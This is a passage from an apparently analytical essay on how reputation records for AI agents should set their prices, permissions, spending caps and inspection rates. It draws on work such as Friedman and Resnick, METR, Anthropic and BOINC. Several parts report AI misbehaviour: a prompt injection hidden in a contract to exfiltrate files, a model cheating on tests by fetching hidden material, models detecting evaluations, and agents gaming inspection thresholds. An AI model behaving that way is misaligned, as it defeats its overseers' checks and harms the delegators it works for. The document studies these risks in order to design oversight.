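The differences, weighted by the chance that each contract takes place, add up to an expected cost of about €135 for the trial. B has a 57% chance of completing all three contracts. If it does, its score is 0.875, and each later contract costs €290 with B, compared with €333 with A. Allowing for the chance that B fails, the trial saves about €24 per later contract, so it takes six of them to recover its cost. That would take three years for a company with two such contracts a year. If B's results are public, twenty companies can share the saving while only one bears the cost, so each would prefer that another company run the trial.

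Pallais (2014) made and tested this argument about human workers in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*. She explains that hiring an inexperienced worker produces information about that worker's ability. If the information is public, the worker gets the benefit, so firms hire too few beginners unless beginners can compensate them. B could not do so through its price, because it would have to charge minus €67 to match A on the contract.

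In her field experiment, Pallais hired 952 workers in an online marketplace and gave them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved a worker's later employment, and so did getting a detailed evaluation rather than a coarse one. Pallais chose the workers at random, so she did not get this result by picking the most promising ones.

*Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few novice freelancers lower their initial wages to make up for having no reputation. Its survey suggests that this is because they think employers take a low wage as a sign of low quality, and because they are unsure of their own ability. To test how such beliefs affect hiring, the researchers randomised the wages that novices offered on 703 jobs. An AI agent's operator can lower the agent's price by changing a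 setting, but a delegator might still take the low price as a sign of low quality.

The problem of shared information also applies to AI agents, and may be worse for them. A good freelancer has limited hours, but an operator can run many copies of a good translation agent, so one delegator's discovery can benefit a whole market. However, the agent may have changed by next month, so the discovery may not stay useful for as long as it would with a freelancer. Neither experiment tested AI agents, and I know of no reason to expect effects of the same size with them.

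### Free names and the cost of distrust

The alternative of treating every newcomer well until it misbehaves fails when new names are free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why, using a model in which players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what a player has done under its current name. In each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

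When names are permanent, players can follow a rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If new names are free, a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer whom others treat well, which is called whitewashing.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway. Online traders of Magic cards had a similar custom, in which the newcomer posted a card first and hoped that the established trader would reciprocate. The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating once and starting again. In a large population where mistakes are very rare, the required frequency and the resulting average payoff per round are:

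frequency of cheating newcomers = 1 / [(1 − α) × (2 − α)]

average payoff = 1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.95 instead of 1. If a fifth leave, the payoff falls to 0.89. Markets where agents come and go quickly would therefore lose more of the possible payoff.

Penalizing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would spare few honest ones in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake that looks like cheating in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once mistakes are possible, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues, where every newcomer is treated worse at first. When agents can take new names freely, honest newcomers therefore face some distrust, even if every delegator judges sensibly.

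The matching rule determines how large the dues are. Take an agent with 14 successes in 20 tasks:

| Rule | With its record | Under a new name |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score minus one standard deviation | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Beta score | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Beta score plus one standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Under the exploratory rule, this mediocre agent does slightly better by abandoning its history. A delegator that wants to explore therefore needs some other way to discourage agents from taking new names.

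A good record can also be worth abandoning. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation attracts business and who can cheat once, take part of the value that clients have entrusted to it, and start again. Put simply, honesty pays if:

business lost by starting again + cost of returning + stake lost > immediate gain from cheating

Clients bring more work to an agent with a better reputation and entrust more value to it. Gatta and colleagues distinguish how good an agent's ratings are from how much history supports them. If an agent can rebuild a convincing history quickly, it loses little by starting again. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish whether the operators of existing agents behave this way.

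### What can replace a history

An agent whose record offers too little evidence can offer the delegator a stake. Suppose B deposits €536, which goes to the manufacturer if the translation fails. The expected cost of using B for the contract falls from €440 to €333, the same as for A. The offer also suggests that B expects to fail fewer than about 7 contracts in 100, because above that rate it would lose more in stakes than it earns from its €40 fee, even before running costs. If the manufacturer notices only half of the failures, the stake has to double to have the same effect.

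This calculation assumes that B has €536 and that somebody can decide fairly whether it failed. Friedman and Resnick point out that forfeiting a bond requires a central authority. They also consider entry fees, which need no such judgement but exclude poorer participants and may still be too small to deter rich ones. A bond burdens an honest agent less than a fee does because the agent gets it back, but it still ties up money. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger bond makes cheating less attractive but honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort the agent puts in.

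Low-risk first tasks limit the damage instead. The assistant could start B on product descriptions, or let it work in a sandbox, a closed environment where its errors do no harm. In Friedman and Resnick's model, starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient than making them pay dues, because everyone loses the value of the larger jobs, whereas someone receives the dues. But the players in that model differ only in whether they choose to cooperate. When the assistant doesn't know whether B can translate a contract, small jobs have the extra benefit of revealing this at low risk, provided they are similar enough to the contract.

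A demonstration task can be much closer to the real one. The assistant could give B an old contract that a lawyer has already translated and compare the two translations. Software makes this test easy to repeat, but B's operator could use a better model for the demonstration than for paying clients. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. AgentReputation recommends generating new test tasks, because agents can learn to pass familiar ones. Mixing demonstrations with real work, without telling B which is which, would also help.

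An attestation lets a new agent draw on someone else's reputation. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a trust layer between agents in which an agent inherits some standing from the trusted agents that vouch for it. The assistant should ask what those agents would lose if B failed, because a recommendation is worth little if the agent giving it has nothing to lose.

A different kind of certificate limits how many names a party can have, without vouching for the party's quality. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary checks a person's real identity and issues at most one certificate per person in each market. It can use a blind signature to sign the new identifier without seeing it. Other participants know that the holder cannot obtain a second certificate, but not who the holder is. They can trust newcomers who hold one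 and distrust everyone else. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, since a company may have good reasons to run many agents.

The assistant might also infer a newcomer's ability from similar agents. Suppose other agents from the same operator have translated 16 of 20 contracts successfully. If each of those results counts a quarter as much as the newcomer's own, the newcomer starts with 4 successes and 1 failure, which raises its Beta score from 0.50 to 0.71. A whitewasher, an agent that takes a new identity to escape a bad record, would get the same head start, so generous inference reduces the disadvantage of starting over. Xia and Wang inferred ability only from the same agent's other skills, and under their zero-evidence gate this newcomer would still get no credit for contracts.

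AgentReputation mentions stakes, sandboxed tasks and demonstrations but leaves the right balance between them to future experiments. For the supply contract, I would begin with demonstrations, because they show how well the agent translates legal text before anything is at risk. A stake is more useful when the agent is clearly capable but might cut corners.

### What does the record belong to?

All of this assumes that the record the assistant reads belongs to the agent that will do the work. A record might belong to the language model, to the model together with its prompt and tools, to one running deployment with its own memory, or to the operator. An agent can keep its name even when the provider changes the model, a developer rewrites the prompt, or a company sells the whole service.

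The model alone is too broad a category for a reputation record, because agents that use the same model can have different strengths. In the AppWorld data that Xia and Wang analysed, the best agents for payments and for music both used GPT-4o, but with different scaffolds, the software that organises the model's steps. The best agent for phone tasks used GPT-4 Turbo with a third scaffold.

A record filed under a name has the opposite weakness, because the name can outlive the system it originally referred to. *Governable Individuals* (2026) raises this problem for robots and other embodied agents that keep learning, whose activity logs are attached to a registered name. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) tries to define an agent by its identity, memory and executable code, so that it remains the same agent when it moves to another server or uses another model. The paper distinguishes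 such a migration from a restart, a copy and a descendant, and its protocol aims to prevent two machines from both acting as the one authorised agent.

This definition helps establish who is responsible for an unfinished task, but the assistant can't use it to predict how well the next translation will go. After a change of model, Agent A may still be the same contracting party but translate quite differently. It therefore makes sense to keep responsibility for past breaches with the operator and to attach performance results to the exact combination of model, prompt and tools that produced them.

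### How much a change of model matters

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing only an agent's model. They gave three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of three occasions when the assistant had resisted pressure to cut corners.

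Each model then faced one workplace scenario from each of 12 regulated fields. Each scenario had eight versions, which differed in the kind of pressure and in whether the instructions explicitly demanded compliance, making 96 test items. The model first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose what to do in the scenario, and then answered an objection to its choice. A separate model judged the answers. Kang and colleagues also repeated the test with an unchanged agent in a fresh session, to see how much its behaviour varied without any changes. They also ran it without the description and memories. There were 5,760 runs in total.

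Changing the model significantly shifted compliance in some cases but not in others. The models' self-reports would not have revealed the difference, because all of them predicted full compliance. The description and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and had a negligible effect in the other two. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent with intact files will behave as before after a change of model.

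The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary updates because it compared models from different families, used three short memories instead of months of work, and measured compliance, which is only part of what a translation client cares about. Kang and colleagues cite some evidence on updates within a family. Chen and others found that behaviour changed substantially between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Goyal and Ray tested how well an agent's memory survives a model upgrade. Memories in a fixed format transferred reliably, but with compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the model change.

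### What an update should do to the record

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes a strict rule: when a provider changes the model behind an agent, the earlier evidence expires and the agent must be validated again. The assistant could also keep the old results in full or give them less weight. If A changes its model after 20 tasks, these choices lead to very different scores:

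| Treatment of the old results | A's score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in full | 0.864 | 0.072 |
| Count each as a quarter of a task | 0.786 | 0.145 |
| Discard them | 0.500 | 0.289 |

If an agent keeps its whole record after an update, its operator can earn a reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Discarding the whole record lowers the scores of good agents when they update, which could lead their operators to postpone security fixes or hide the change. It also gives bad agents a permitted way to whitewash their records. For example, a translation agent with 4 successes in 20 tasks has a score of 0.23, which could rise to 0.50 if its operator released a new version.

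Giving the old version's record less weight is a reasonable compromise until someone tests the new version, but the one-quarter weight in the table is arbitrary. The assistant can get better evidence by giving both versions the same fresh contracts. Repeating old jobs is less informative if the agent still remembers the corrections. Until the new version has results, it should not score higher than the old one, because otherwise an agent with a poor record would still gain from being updated.

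Any such rule depends on somebody noticing the change. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* claims that no current protocol can detect when a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged advertisement. An operator that rents its model from another company may not know about the replacement either. Requiring a version number in every entry would catch the changes that operators know about and admit to. To catch the rest, a delegator could regularly run a small private set of test tasks.

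### Sold names and copied agents

An operator can sell an agent's identity by handing over its passwords and cryptographic keys. Friedman and Resnick mention two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, names pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, which makes a good reputation less informative, though not worthless. In the other, however, the chance to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end, since a damaged name would sell for less.

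Banning sales would remove that incentive but would be hard to enforce. Recording sales seems more useful. If the buyer of A keeps its model, prompt and tools, the 18 successes in 20 tasks are still some evidence of how well it translates, but the buyer has not yet shown that it keeps contracts confidential. If the buyer also replaces the model, the assistant is dealing with a new agent that has kept A's name.

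An exact copy of A should translate about as well as A, so A's results are relevant to it. But if ten copies each list the same 20 tasks as their own, a delegator may think they have completed 200 tasks between them. The copies should share one performance record that counts each new result once.

Even genuinely separate results from copies can contain less information than they appear to. If ten copies translate the same ambiguous liability clause, they may all make the same mistake. When the outcomes of n tasks have an average correlation of r with one another, the information they give about the success rate equals that of a smaller number of independent tasks:

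equivalent independent tasks = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.5, that number is 1.8, and adding more copies would never raise it above 2. Tomašev and colleagues warn, without measurements, that too little diversity among delegatees makes failures more correlated and could cause them to spread. For the purchasing assistant, a second translation agent is therefore a poor backup for A if both run the same model, even if they have different names and operators and both have excellent records.

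## How does reputation set what the agent is allowed to do?

Once the purchasing assistant has chosen a translation agent, it has to decide how much that agent may do. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which an agent with low trust faces strict constraints, such as a cap on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while an agent with a high reputation works with minimal intervention. They give no formula for the caps.

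The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes a more cautious version. A new agent starts with few permissions. The company widens them only when the agent passes a "promotion gate", which means that it has met preset evidence thresholds and that named people have approved the change. Each permission covers one workflow, so an agent that has sorted invoices well for a year gets no extra authority when the company assigns it to contracts. The evidence comes mostly from the company's own tests and monitoring, so a good public reputation alone would not widen an agent's permissions.

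The two proposals also differ on incentives. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to behave well because a damaged reputation would reduce their future earnings. The World Economic Forum lists the lack of a "reputational incentive" among the ways agents differ from employees, and wants governance to make up for it. Both can be right, because the agent's operator, rather than the agent, loses the earnings. The operator can then fix the agent, but that helps only later delegators.

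### What a delegator can adjust

Spending is the easiest thing to limit. A delegator can cap each transaction, the total budget or the number of purchases per hour. Under the payment protocol AP2, it can sign a mandate that authorises an agent to spend on its behalf. The mandate limits how much money the agent can waste, but not the damage from other mistakes, such as a bad translation.

Access to data and tools can be broad or narrow too. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to specify what an agent can do with a resource as well as which resources it can use. For example, an agent might be allowed to read certain rows of a database without changing them. The purchasing assistant could let an agent read the folder of earlier contracts but not edit it.

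The delegator also decides how freely the agent may choose its own steps. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it can break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. The World Economic Forum calls this freedom autonomy and separates it from authority, the agent's permissions to act. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a translation agent might research terminology however it likes but have access to only one file.

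Permission to delegate a task has to be decided separately from permission to do it, because a good translator may be a poor judge of other translators. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent that can't assess a subcontractor might need an outside verifier's approval before delegating to it.

### A cap based on expected loss

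One way to turn a score into a limit is to fix the average loss that the delegator will accept on a task. Suppose the assistant accepts €50. If a failure costs the full amount at risk, the expected loss is that amount times the chance of failure, which gives:

largest amount at risk = 50 / (1 − score)

| Agent | Beta score | Cap | Score minus one standard deviation | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.864 | €367 | 0.792 | €240 |
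| B | 0.800 | €250 | 0.637 | €138 |

The amount at risk is what a bad translation could cost the company, which can be far more than the agent's fee. With the plain Beta score, a newcomer's cap is €100, and each success adds €50 until the first failure, which cuts the cap of an agent with a long record roughly in half.

The supply contract puts €2,000 at risk, which is above every cap in the table. An agent that had never failed would need a record of 38 tasks to qualify for it. The assistant could instead have a lawyer check the translation. To bring the expected loss down to €50, the lawyer would have to catch about 82% of A's failures or 88% of B's. A's much longer record therefore lowers the required catch rate only slightly, and with this much at risk, the quality of the check matters more than the choice between the two agents.

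The formula's most important assumption is that large tasks are no more likely to fail than small ones. An agent that deliberately saved its failures for valuable jobs would defeat the formula. It also assumes that the score is the right probability for this kind of work, and that a failure can't cost more than the amount at risk, although a leaked contract could. The formula limits each task separately, so 20 tasks at the cap would have an expected loss of €1,000, and a shared fault could make many of them fail together.

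### Longer tasks fail more often

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the model an 80% horizon of over three hours.

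As an illustration, suppose the horizons are exactly 3 and 16 hours. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, drawn through those two points, gives these chances of success and these caps for an accepted loss of €50:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | €932 |
| 1 hour | 91% | €547 |
| 3 hours | 80% | €250 |
| 8 hours | 64% | €139 |
| 16 hours | 50% | €100 |

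An agent with a long record of one-hour tasks would get a cap of about €547. If a delegator applied that cap to an eight-hour task, its expected loss would be €197, nearly four times what it meant to accept.

These chances are averages over many tasks, and individual tasks can be much easier or harder. Among METR's tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an acceptable average could therefore fail every time if a delegator keeps assigning it the same kind of job, though a single trial would be a useful warning.

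METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear, automatically checkable answers. In METR's earlier work, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The purchasing assistant therefore can't use the 3-hour figure to decide how long a contract it can safely hand over.

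METR's more recent *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models' capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An agent with an excellent record on work that software can check may still be a poor choice for work that needs judgement.

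Results from more realistic work are also less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's models can handle with 80% reliability on the company's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports on GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It gives agents up to eight hours for each realistic task. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. The 12% doesn't predict how agents would perform on ordinary office work, because the test was designed to be hard and safety filters lowered some of the overall scores.

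The assistant can partly correct for task length by counting only past tasks about as long and difficult as the new one. With 3 successes in its 4 contracts, A has a Beta score of 0.67 for that kind of work, and its cap falls from €367 to €150. B, which has no past contracts, would start at the newcomer's cap of €100. These caps suit the new task better but are based on less evidence.

### Permission for one task at a time

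For routine work that is easy to undo, Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission if its reputation score exceeds a threshold. For sensitive systems, even an agent with a high score would get access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. Where appropriate, a person or a third party would have to approve that access first.

One reason is that an outsider may be steering the agent. The supplier's contract could contain hidden instructions for the translation agent to send out every file it can open. This is a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. A's 18 successes on harmless documents are weak evidence of how it would handle a malicious one. Limiting A's access to one contract until Friday means it can leak only that contract, rather than every contract in the folder, as it could with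 standing access to the whole folder.

Rare but very large losses are another reason. If leaking the folder would cost the company €1 million, the €50 rule would require an agent to complete 19,998 tasks flawlessly before it got access. Few translation agents could build such a record before their operators changed the underlying model.

Approving every task takes time, but a delegator can limit approvals to the actions that could do the most damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents using the company's models, and classed 0.8% as irreversible. If only irreversible actions needed approval, a task with 100 calls would need it about once at that rate, although some reversible actions also deserve a check.

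The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 93% approval rate in discussing how people handle agents' permissions. The high rate could mean that most requests were reasonable, or that people had stopped reading them.

The company behind the code editor Cursor uses allowlists and sandboxing for many commands, and a classifier to review actions that need judgement in context. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often then find a safer way to continue. About 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions the classifier misses.

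### Authority along a chain

Suppose A wants to pass the contract's technical annexes to a specialist agent, C. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, C may do only what both its own permissions and A's permissions allow. If A can't send email, C can't send email on this job, even if it does for other clients. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and have A pass on only the access the sub-task requires. C would then see the annexes but not the liability clause, so an attacker who took over C could not reach the rest of the contract.

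They suggest enforcing this with digital tokens. The assistant gives A a token that opens one folder for reading, and A restricts the token to the annexes before passing it to C. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data, has no built-in support for such limits. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it gives the caller full use of a tool, so developers would have to add the restrictions themselves.

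A also has to divide its budget among the agents it delegates to, because they all spend from it. If A has €20 for terminology services and gives C and two other agents a limit of €20 each, none of their limits exceeds A's, but together they can spend €60.

The loss-based cap should shrink as well. If the translation succeeds only when both agents do their parts correctly, with independent chances of 0.864 for A and 0.80 for C, the whole job has a 0.69 chance of success, and the cap falls from €367 to €162. This lower cap would be too strict if A's record already included subcontracted work, because A's score would then reflect some of its subcontractors' failures.

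In long delegation chains, the person who set the task may not know who is doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent that earns €60 on a job could hardly cover a €1 million leak, so it would have to stop and ask for access to the contract folder.

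### Counting whether the agent kept to its limits

A capable agent can finish a task by doing something the delegator did not allow. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained hidden test material instead of solving the problem within the rules. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's account before publication.

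METR found that a model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to use forbidden shortcuts. An agent's record also depends on how these shortcuts are counted. If a forbidden shortcut counts as a success, it raises the agent's score and gives the agent more authority. If it counts as an ordinary failure, a delegator can't tell an agent that breaks rules from one that makes mistakes.

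The record should therefore score compliance separately, as Tomašev and colleagues propose with their safety score. Suppose A completed 18 of 20 tasks but obeyed all its restrictions in only 16. Its Beta score is still 0.864 for completion, but 17/22, or 0.77, for compliance. The assistant might let A translate the contract but refuse it access to the folder.

This second score will probably be too high, because the delegator has to notice a breach before it can record one. METR looks for cheating in its test runs using language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several people then check the suspicious runs. Few companies would check a €60 translation that thoroughly. The number of breaches may also be of little use without a measure of how serious they were. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx. If nearly every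 agent breaks some rule, a delegator needs to know whether an agent exceeded a word limit or opened a forbidden file.

### How much autonomy people give agents

The best evidence on how people give agents more autonomy comes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

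Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues describe minimal intervention, whereas these users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often.

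The data don't establish that good performance caused the change. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. Anthropic also notes that some users may have been changing the default setting to suit their preferences. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had become more reliable, but the tasks and the users' skills could have changed too.

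Human oversight can decrease as tasks become more complex. Among agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

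Anthropic's figures are about trust that people built by using an agent themselves. A company choosing a translation agent from a public record hasn't used the agent, and the study didn't test whether a high reputation score would lead the company to grant the same freedom.

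## How does reputation change the way work is monitored?

Checking a translation costs the purchasing assistant money and takes time it may not have before Friday. A good record should let it check less. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify which kinds of monitoring it can cut back, but they set out the choices along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
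| Target | Judge the final result | Track intermediate steps and resource use |
| Observability | Infer progress from side effects, such as changed files | Ask the agent for its status, or receive a stream of events |
| Transparency | See only inputs and outputs | Inspect the agent's reasoning and memory |
| Privacy | The agent reveals its data and drafts | The agent proves its work correct without revealing data |
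| Topology | Monitor only the agent you hired | Rely on signed reports about its subcontractors |

A good record can most plausibly justify lighter monitoring on the first three dimensions, where the intensive option mainly takes more computing and attention. The assistant might read A's finished translation and skip the drafts, or ask for a progress report once a day instead of every hour. The choice on privacy depends on how sensitive the data is, which a good record doesn't change, and topology depends on whether the agent subcontracts. Even on the first dimension, Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential to track the steps of long or critical tasks, and of tasks where the method matters as much as the result.

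### When an inspection pays for itself

To decide whether to inspect a finished translation, the assistant can compare the cost of the inspection with the loss it would prevent on average. It should inspect as long as:

(1 − score) × chance of catching a failure × loss > cost of inspection

Suppose a bad translation of a sales brochure would cost the company €300, and a reviewer who charges €30 would catch 90% of failures in time to prevent the loss. Inspection is then worth the fee for any agent with a score below 0.889. A's score is 0.864, so inspecting its work saves an average of €37 before the €30 fee, and the assistant hires the reviewer. Five more successes would put A exactly on the threshold. A sixth would raise its score to 25/28, or 0.893, and reduce the average saving to €29, which is less than the fee. If A then failed once, its score would drop to 0.862, and it would need eight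 more successes before inspection was again not worth the fee.

The threshold depends heavily on the loss. With the same reviewer, an agent that has never failed would need these records to avoid inspection:

| Loss from a bad translation | Inspection pays below a score of | Flawless tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| €30 | never pays | 0 |
| €100 | 0.667 | 2 |
| €300 | 0.889 | 8 |
| €2,000 | 0.983 | 59 |
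| €1 million | 0.99997 | 29,999 |

Reputation mainly affects whether the assistant inspects jobs of moderate value. The assistant can skip inspecting small jobs whichever agent does them, and hardly any agent could build a record long enough to justify skipping inspection of very valuable ones.

The rule leaves out two benefits of inspection. One is deterrence. Suppose A can save €5 by skipping its final revision, but the reviewer catches this in 90% of inspections, and A then loses its €60 fee. Skipping the revision is profitable for A unless the assistant inspects at least 9% of A's work. The rule stops all inspections once A's score passes 0.889, and an operator that knows the threshold can tell when this happens.

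Inspection also adds evidence to the agent's record, and the record stops receiving this evidence when inspection stops. To collect more evidence before it stops inspecting, an assistant could use the cautious score, which subtracts one standard deviation. It would then inspect A's next 20 successes instead of the next six.

Random inspections preserve some of both benefits and cost little when an agent has only just passed the threshold. After subtracting the losses prevented, inspecting one brochure in ten costs the assistant about €0.11 per brochure at a score of 0.893 and about €2.73 at a score of 0.99.

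### Volunteer computers that earn fewer checks

Scientific projects have long used a similar rule for home computers. BOINC is open-source software that sends a project's calculations to volunteers' computers, some of which may be faulty or run by people who cheat. In the basic check (Anderson, 2019, *BOINC*), the server gives each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their answers agree. If they don't, it sends more copies until enough answers agree or it reaches a limit. This check uses at least half of the project's computing capacity.

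BOINC offers adaptive replication to recover most of that capacity. The server counts how many jobs in a row have passed the comparison, with a separate count for each computer and each version of a program, because some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their graphics processor. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and the proportion falls towards zero as the count rises.

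Counting consecutive successes penalizes a failure much more than the Beta rule does. An agent with 99 successes followed by one failure has a Beta score of 0.98, but its current run is zero. An earlier BOINC rule was almost as strict. A volunteer quoted it in *Scheduling configurations updated* (ignasi, 2009), a discussion on the GPUGRID project's message board. The server gave each new computer an estimated error rate of 0.1, multiplied it by 0.95 after each correct result, and added 0.1 after each wrong one. A new computer therefore needed 14 correct results to get below 0.05, and a computer at 0.05 that made one mistake needed 22 to get back below it. Such strictness makes sense for hardware, since a computer that starts to fail will often keep failing. It could also suit AI agents, whose operators can change the underlying model overnight.

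World Community Grid, a volunteer computing network supported by IBM, let trusted computers work alone on jobs in its search for dengue drugs. In July 2008, a technician reported in the network's *DDDT Single Redundancy Change* (2008) that 88.5% of jobs were going to these computers. About four weeks later, the network completed more than 11,000 jobs in one day using an average of 1.228 results per job, compared with about 2.2 before the change. The same computers could therefore complete about 80% more jobs.

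The technician said confidence in the results was essentially unchanged, but did not give a measured rate at which the server had accepted wrong results. Of the 1.228 results per job, the server caught 0.067 that were errors or invalid. World Community Grid did not plan to reduce the checks much further. Even without any duplicate results, it could have completed only about 15% more jobs, and it expected a much larger effect on confidence.

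*Performance Prediction and Analysis of BOINC Projects* (Estrada, Taufer and Anderson, 2009) gives figures for two other applications on the same network in October 2008, counting only results that computers had returned without reporting an error. Comparison with other copies showed that 78 of 26,165 results (0.3%) were invalid in one application and 14,978 of 1,215,593 (1.2%) in the other. If the trusted computers in the dengue search had erred at the higher rate, about one accepted result in a hundred would have been wrong. The true rate was probably lower, because the server had chosen those computers for their good records.

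Whether such an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the results. A regular on the forum argued that another of the network's projects, which analysed 90 million images for a reference database, still needed to confirm every result, because no laboratory test would reveal a mistake later. MilkyWay@home, an astronomy project, planned to set the share of each computer's results it checked equal to that computer's error rate, with a minimum of 10%. This minimum would be just enough to deter A from skipping its revision. In *adaptive validation*, Travis (2010) announced a version for the same project that also took into account the value of each result. The server always checked results that would improve the project's searches, and used the computer's error rate only to decide how often to check the others.

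BOINC still offers the method, according to its documentation page *Job replication*, last edited in March 2026. *AgentReputation* proposes a similar method for AI agents, in which a policy engine would use an agent's record to set how thoroughly others check its work. It also says a violation should trigger stricter checks on later tasks. However, the savings in volunteer computing are a poor guide to what delegators could save with AI agents, for two reasons.

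Software can check a calculation by comparing the results from two computers, which should be the same or nearly the same. Checking a contract translation takes more work and is less reliable, because two good translations will differ in almost every sentence and somebody has to judge whether the differences matter. The assistant could compare the facts that should match, such as amounts and dates, but this would not catch a badly translated liability clause.

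Second, an agent may be able to guess what the inspector expects. Anderson notes that when a calculation nearly always gives the same answer, a cheat can return that answer every time and usually pass. The remedy is for the program to also return values from intermediate steps. An agent that reviews contracts could exploit the same weakness by always reporting "no problems found", so a delegator could ask it to quote the clauses it examined. Even an agent with a good record should therefore have to provide evidence of its steps when the final answer is easy to guess.

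More checking also doesn't make up for poor workers. Estrada and colleagues simulated a BOINC project with error rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, and with two, three or four copies of each job. Extra copies did not compensate for higher error rates, and at 60% they reduced the number of valid results, used more storage and caused longer delays. A purchasing assistant with a very unreliable translator should find a different translator instead of paying for a third reviewer.

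### When the agent misses a checkpoint

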